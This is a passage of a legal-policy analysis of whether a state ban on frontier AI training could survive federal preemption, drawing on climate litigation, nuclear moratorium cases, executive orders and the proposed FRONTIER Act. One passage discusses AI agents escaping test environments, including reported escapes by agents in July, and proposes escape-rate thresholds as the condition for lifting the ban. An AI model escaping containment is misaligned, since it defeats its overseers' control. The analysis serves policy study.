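The U.S. Supreme Court may soon say more about how far state law can address global harm. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon Mobil and Suncor Energy in 2018 for the local costs of climate change, and Colorado's highest court let the case proceed. The Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal, *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, on 5 October 2026 and had not ruled by 20 November (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026). Their article, *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*, also reports that two federal district courts recently struck down New York's Climate Change Superfund Act, one of several state laws designed to make fossil-fuel companies pay for climate damage.

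The Trump administration supports the companies. In a brief quoted in Isaac's *The Hidden Tax On Your Energy Bill That No One Voted For*, the Justice Department asked whether one city may use one state's law to dictate how "the rest of the world" handles a global problem, and answered "Absolutely not". The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, told the justices that a state may not regulate conduct elsewhere "based solely on attenuated effects on the state", according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. Boulder's lawyer replied that the city was not trying to solve climate change and only wanted the companies to pay a fair share of local costs.

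The National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains that the difference between where pollution starts and where it does damage was central to the argument. The damage occurs in Colorado, and the companies want to stop the state from applying its law to emissions from everywhere else. A state that banned training would be regulating the source. In *International Paper Co. v. Ouellette* (1987), the Supreme Court would not let Vermont landowners use Vermont law against a New York paper mill that polluted Lake Champlain, but left them free to sue under New York law. A victory for the companies on this ground could therefore leave the model statute unharmed, and might even help it by confirming that the source state is the right one to act.

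Other grounds for a ruling would be more dangerous for the state. Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly said that the Court had treated interstate air and water pollution as a federal matter since 1972. If the Court extended that reasoning to any harm that crosses borders, a developer would argue that it covers escaped AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *Future of Climate Liability Litigation Up in the Air in Suncor*, the companies also argue that these suits intrude on federal power over foreign affairs because some of the emissions came from other countries. A developer could cite a broad ruling for them on that point against any state law with a global purpose, although the model statute would not make anyone pay for conduct abroad.

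The justices may not decide any of this. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* reported that they seemed reluctant to hold that the Constitution forbids such suits, though they doubted the suits could succeed. Several asked whether the case had reached them too early. Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself, so the remaining eight could split evenly, which would leave the Colorado decision in place and set no national precedent. CBS News expects a ruling by the summer of 2027. A legislature that took up a training ban in January might already have voted on it by then.

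## Nuclear plant moratoria and displacement by federal law

In June 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants. The state's Energy Commission could not certify one until it found that the federal government had approved "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". Plants already under construction, such as Diablo Canyon, could go ahead. The ban looked temporary, but it has lasted fifty years because the United States still has no permanent disposal site for this waste.

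The model statute borrows this form. It could also face the same challenge as California's law, because a valid federal law can displace an otherwise constitutional state ban.

### A condition that nobody met

Rhode Island restricted nuclear construction in 1974, and twelve more states followed it and California, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Their restrictions differ. Oregon requires a federal waste repository and a statewide vote, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*. Rhode Island and Vermont require the legislature's approval, while the Department of Energy describes Minnesota's law as an outright ban.

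After New Jersey repealed its restrictions in April 2026, eight states still had long-standing moratoria, according to the industry institute's count reported in World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*. They are California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. Connecticut has partly lifted its moratorium, and New York keeps one only in parts of Long Island. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed theirs between 2016 and 2022, and Illinois lifted the last part of its ban at the beginning of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

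These states lifted their moratoria before anyone had solved the waste problem. New Jersey had required a federally approved disposal method, but none existed. Its new law lets officials approve a plant if it can store waste safely, which existing plants already do. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance attributes the recent repeals to rising electricity demand, climate policy and the hope of new investment. A legislature can apparently keep an unmet condition for decades and then drop it once it wants the banned activity enough.

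The conditional form still suits a training ban. It ties the ban to a particular unsolved problem and specifies what would end it. Lifting the ban would not require another vote in the legislature, as lifting Michigan's cloning ban would. But California made its condition depend on the federal government, which it did not control, and an AI training ban could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose the ban lasted until a federal agency approved a method for keeping large models under control. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that works voluntarily with several developers. It has no power to approve such a method, so the state would be waiting for an approval that nobody could give.

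A state agency could instead require a measurable result, such as no escapes in 10,000 attempts by AI agents to break out of a standard test environment. A model that passed would have a true escape rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence. At that upper limit, a company running 1,200 agents, as OpenAI was in July, would still have about a 30 percent chance of at least one escape. If the test required a million failed attempts, that chance would fall to about 0.4 percent. These calculations treat each attempt as independent, but the July agents shared what they learned.

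The test would also provide little evidence about a model that nobody had trained yet, so the agency could raise the threshold in steps. If models trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations passed, it would permit runs of up to 10²⁷ operations and test the resulting models. Developers would have a realistic way out of the ban, and the state would not have to certify in one decision that every future model was safe.

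### Why California won in 1983

Congress can displace state law by saying so in a statute, or by regulating a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state regulation. Federal law also displaces a state law if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

Two utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, sued over the 1976 law. The federal Atomic Energy Act did not expressly forbid the moratorium, so they argued that Congress had occupied the field and that the moratorium conflicted with federal policy. The Supreme Court decided the case in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

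Justice Byron White agreed with the utilities that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety. Since 1954 a federal commission had licensed reactors and decided how their owners must protect the public from radiation. White wrote that federal law would displace a state moratorium "grounded in safety concerns."

But Congress had left the states their traditional authority over electric utilities, including whether an area needed another power plant and what it would cost customers. A 1959 amendment preserved state regulation "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". The outcome therefore depended on why California had acted.

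California gave an economic reason for its moratorium. If no one could permanently dispose of used fuel, storage space would run out, and utilities might have to shut down reactors that customers were still paying for. A committee of the state Assembly had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". White accepted this explanation and declined to look for the legislature's true motive. He observed that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that a state determined to stop nuclear construction could still refuse each plant on economic grounds.

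The Court also rejected the utilities' other arguments, with no justice dissenting. Federal regulators had decided that plants could operate safely while the waste problem remained unsolved. White reasoned that this decision showed plants were safe to build, but not necessarily worth paying for. Congress also wanted to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs".

A training ban would have trouble using California's defence because its natural purpose is safety, the purpose White ruled out. If Congress occupied the field of frontier AI safety, legislative findings about escaped agents and mass casualties would become evidence that federal law displaced the ban, even though the same findings would help the state under rational-basis review and *O'Brien*. A legislature could instead cite an economic purpose, such as protecting households from higher electricity bills. But data centres that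 only run finished models would raise bills too, so that purpose would fit a training ban much less well than California's economic purpose fitted its law.

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but would have let a state ban nuclear plants even for safety reasons. In his view, Congress had taken over only the question of how to build and run a plant safely, and a state could still decide whether to have one. That distinction would favor a training ban, since the model statute does not tell developers how to train. But White's majority rejected it, so a state could rely on it only if a later court adopted it or Congress wrote a narrower law for AI.

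### Another word for safety

Vermont tried to close an operating plant, Entergy's Vermont Yankee reactor, whose original federal licence ran until March 2012. A 2006 state law required the legislature's approval for the plant to operate after that date, and in 2010 the state senate voted 26 to 4 against approval. Federal regulators then renewed the licence for twenty years.

In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit held that federal law displaced the state's requirement. Vermont's lawyers offered reasons such as energy planning and cost, but the judges examined years of hearings and concluded that legislators were mainly concerned with safety. Legislators had known that safety was not a permitted reason, and during one discussion someone suggested finding another word for it.

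The judges also doubted Vermont's economic reasons. Vermont Yankee sold its power on the wholesale market, and local utilities did not have to buy it, so the state could not easily claim to be protecting utility customers from a bad investment. Within two weeks of winning, Entergy announced that it would close the plant because it was losing money.

Six years later the Supreme Court considered motive again, in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). A company wanted to mine the largest known uranium deposit in the United States, but since the 1980s Virginia had refused to accept applications until its legislature created a permit programme. Federal regulators control the processing of uranium ore and the storage of its radioactive waste, but not mining on private land. The company argued that Virginia had banned mining only because it feared the later, federally regulated steps.

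Virginia won 6–3, but the justices divided three ways over motive. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for himself and two others, refused to look for a hidden purpose, partly because lawyers might cross-examine legislators in court. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others agreed that Congress had left mining to the states, but saw no need to discuss motives more broadly. Chief Justice John Roberts and the other dissenters would have let the company argue that Virginia was using its power over mining to regulate nuclear safety.

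The decision helps a state whose ban covers conduct that Congress has not regulated. Gorsuch distinguished the 1983 case because California's law came close to a core federal power over building reactors. A training ban would resemble California's law more than Virginia's ban on mining if Congress licensed training itself, but it would be closer to Virginia's if Congress regulated only the release of finished models.

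### No federal law on training

No federal statute appears to license, limit or prohibit frontier training as of early December 2026. The closest thing to a general rule was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In early June 2026 he signed an order that set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but participation is voluntary, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Federal export controls restrict where companies may send advanced chips, but they do not authorise anyone to train a model in any state.

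Express preemption therefore fails because no federal statute expressly preempts the ban, and field preemption fails because Congress has not regulated the field. A developer can comply with both the model statute and federal law by training elsewhere. A direct conflict could arise if the federal government ordered a company to train a model for national defence, but the model statute avoids this by exempting training that the government commissions.

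The remaining argument is that a ban obstructs federal purposes. The administration wants American "dominance" in AI, and a state that closed its data centres to frontier training would hinder that. But in *Virginia Uranium* Gorsuch wrote that a "brooding federal interest" is not enough, and that a challenger must identify a federal statute or a constitutional provision that displaces the state law. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, but it reflects a basic feature of preemption, that Congress makes the law that displaces state law. Presidents can also displace state law through treaties and some agreements with other countries, but none of these covers AI training.

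### The executive order, the FTC and Colorado

President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force. Under the Justice Department memo that set it up, the task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's policy. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme, and the Commerce Department was due to identify such laws by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

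An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue a state, but it cannot create the legal grounds they need to win. Losing the broadband money is a more practical threat. A state that expected $300 million might hesitate to pass a training ban even if its lawyers were sure of winning in court. The state could argue that Congress never authorised the condition, since presidents generally may not add new conditions to money that Congress has appropriated, but the money might not arrive while that case was pending.

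Without a federal statute to rely on, the task force would probably argue that a training ban burdens interstate commerce too heavily. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats local and outside businesses alike usually stands unless its burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The model statute doesn't discriminate against out-of-state businesses, and it lets companies sell models in the state no matter where they train them. The government's economists would describe the economic cost of delayed models, and the state would have to show a local benefit that would remain if companies moved their training elsewhere. In *Ross*, several justices doubted that judges should compare such different things. The state would probably win, though its case is less clear than on preemption.

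On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that offers its own preemption theory. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The executive order had asked the FTC to address state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, on the theory that this deceives consumers.

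A policy statement describes how an agency intends to use its existing powers. It does not bind courts or repeal state laws. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency cannot displace state law unless Congress has given it power to act on the subject. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told the FTC that it has no such authority here. Even if the FTC's theory is correct, it does not apply to the model statute, which does not require anyone to change an AI model's outputs.

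Colorado's AI Act covered decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. xAI challenged it on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. The department objected under the Equal Protection Clause to two provisions that a training ban would not contain. One made companies prevent unintentional disparities, and the other allowed some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

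The pause the parties agreed to in April kept Colorado from enforcing the law while the legislature considered changing it. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that by the time the FTC proposed its statement, Colorado had already repealed the law the agency used as an example. The suits helped persuade Colorado to narrow its law, but they set no precedent against other states because no judge ruled on the claims.

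xAI had less success in Minnesota, which banned software that generates realistic nude images of real people. The Justice Department supported the company there too, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains. xAI appealed. A developer facing a training ban would be unlikely to wait that long, and it could show large losses at once.

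### Would the FRONTIER Act reach a ban?

Congress could settle the matter with a statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It would make large developers publish safety plans, hire auditors and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Under section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state or local government could adopt or enforce a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

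- a developer's disclosure of information about catastrophic risks
- assessments and audits of a developer by someone else
- a developer's reports to governments about safety incidents

Each area concerns information about training or checks on it, so a law that forbids training does not fit comfortably into any of them. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) supports this narrow reading. It describes the clause as aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, none of which is a ban.

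The bill preempts a state law only if the law imposes an obligation with respect to disclosure, auditing or reporting. A developer would argue that a ban is the heaviest obligation of all, and that the model statute imposes it "with respect to" catastrophic risk. However, in *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013), the Supreme Court treated "with respect to" in a transport statute as a real limit on preemption. A court that followed this approach would probably let the basic ban stand.

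The model statute's condition for ending the ban is more vulnerable to preemption. The clause on audits mentions any requirement that a developer obtain certification "or other approval" as a condition of training. A developer could argue that it needs an official's approval before it may train, whatever the state calls it. The state could answer that its agency would make a single finding about training in general, as California's Energy Commission would about nuclear waste. No developer would apply for the finding, and it would lift the ban for every company at once.

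Under the FRONTIER Act, a ban that tightened in stages would be harder to defend if each stage depended on outside tests of particular companies' models. A licence requirement for individual training runs would almost certainly be preempted. The state could argue that the Act's preemption clause, read literally, covers an outsider's check on whether a developer has obtained an approval, rather than the duty to obtain one. But few judges would be likely to accept that a state may require a licence and not be allowed to check for it. Licensing supervised safety experiments would help the state against a free-speech challenge but could expose the law to preemption, so a legislature might have to weaken its free-speech defence to avoid preemption.

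Section 9 would weaken enforcement most. It covers disclosures about a model's training when they relate to monitoring or reducing catastrophic risk, so it would probably displace a duty to report the planned size of each run. In the four-state example, Ohio might keep its ban but see only the 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations performed on its own territory. It could demand records from a data centre owner that only rents out chips, because the bill does not count such an owner as a developer. But Google, Meta and xAI train models in data centres they own.

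Under section 9(c), states could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate people who use or deploy AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases of AI. A training ban fits none of these exceptions because it targets developers. The exception for rules on use applies only if a state imposes no substantive obligations on developers concerning training. Developers would cite that condition as proof that Congress wanted to leave training to federal law. The argument is weak because an exception matters only if section 9(b) covers the state law.

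Developers would have a better argument under section 8, which lets the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, unless the secretary renewed it on new findings. Developers could argue that Congress had chosen to let frontier training continue except in emergencies, and that a permanent state ban would conflict with that choice. The state would answer, as White did in 1983, that federal permission to proceed does not oblige a state to host the activity. It could add that section 8 is the exclusive means for *federal* officials to restrict models on these grounds and does not mention state officials.

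The July bill would probably leave a simple ban in place but remove much of what makes it enforceable. This assumes that a court would find no implied conflict, which is less certain than the rest of the prediction.

### From a freeze to a floor

Congress has considered both stronger and weaker limits on the states. The most drastic was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, proposed in a 2025 budget bill. Hung (2026), writing about a local technology law in Portland, thought it threatened to "erase the space for any local voice". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

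| Proposal | What states would lose | Effect on the model statute |
|---|---|---|
| Budget provision, 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific regulation, for ten years | Unenforceable until the moratorium ended |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating development, for three years | Unenforceable for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties in disclosure, auditing and incident reporting | Ban probably survives, enforcement suffers |
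| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | State laws less protective than the federal one | Ban probably survives |

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have blocked the model statute most clearly. It barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still regulate what happened on or after a model's deployment. Lawyers and reporters disagreed about whether the draft would displace the three existing state laws on frontier developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said it could, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not. There is no such doubt about a ban on training, because it regulates only development.

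On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would replace section 9(b) with "floor preemption". The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November.

A training ban looks more protective than any duty to publish a safety plan. But a developer could argue that the ban is less protective because it would weaken residents' defences against cyberattacks. A judge might then have to compare the lives saved and lost, which courts avoid doing under rational-basis review. Trahan could prevent this by letting states forbid whatever the federal act allows, or by naming an official to decide which law is more protective.

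Neither version is close to becoming law. H.R. 9925 will lapse with the current Congress, and Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by 1 December. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto what they pass. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argued in June that displacing state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise. The election made it more likely that a federal floor would need one too.

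### One national rule or state authority

The Trump administration and most of the technology industry want a single national rule. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that states may define AI products differently and impose contradictory requirements, which would be hardest on small companies. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the CCIA's own assumptions.

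A training ban creates little of the conflict that a company faces when it sells one chatbot in fifty states with contradictory rules. To comply, a developer needs to know where its chips are and how many operations its training run will use. If twenty states banned frontier training, it could obey all twenty bans by training in another state. Most small companies also cannot afford frontier runs.

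The national argument is stronger when it concerns who bears the consequences, because they would reach well beyond the state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who campaigns for state authority, thinks the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, a division under which a training ban belongs to Congress.

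Fiefia answers the obvious objection by saying that Congress has not acted. He wrote a Utah bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the senate, so the administration stopped it without preemption. Fiefia was also among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June against the proposed three-year freeze, and he said at a debate in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

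Alan Butler, EPIC's president, takes a position between the two. He wants Congress to match the strongest protections that states have enacted, and courts to resolve any direct conflicts. However, no state has banned frontier AI training, so Congress has no such ban to match.

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", a familiar argument for letting them try different policies. If one state banned training, others could learn within a year how many companies moved, how much tax revenue the state lost and whether inspectors could detect a covered run. But they could not learn whether the ban had prevented a catastrophe, and if training in a permissive state caused one, the state with the ban would suffer too. This is a good reason to prefer a national rule if Congress is willing to write an adequate one, but a poor reason to forbid states to act while no such rule exists.
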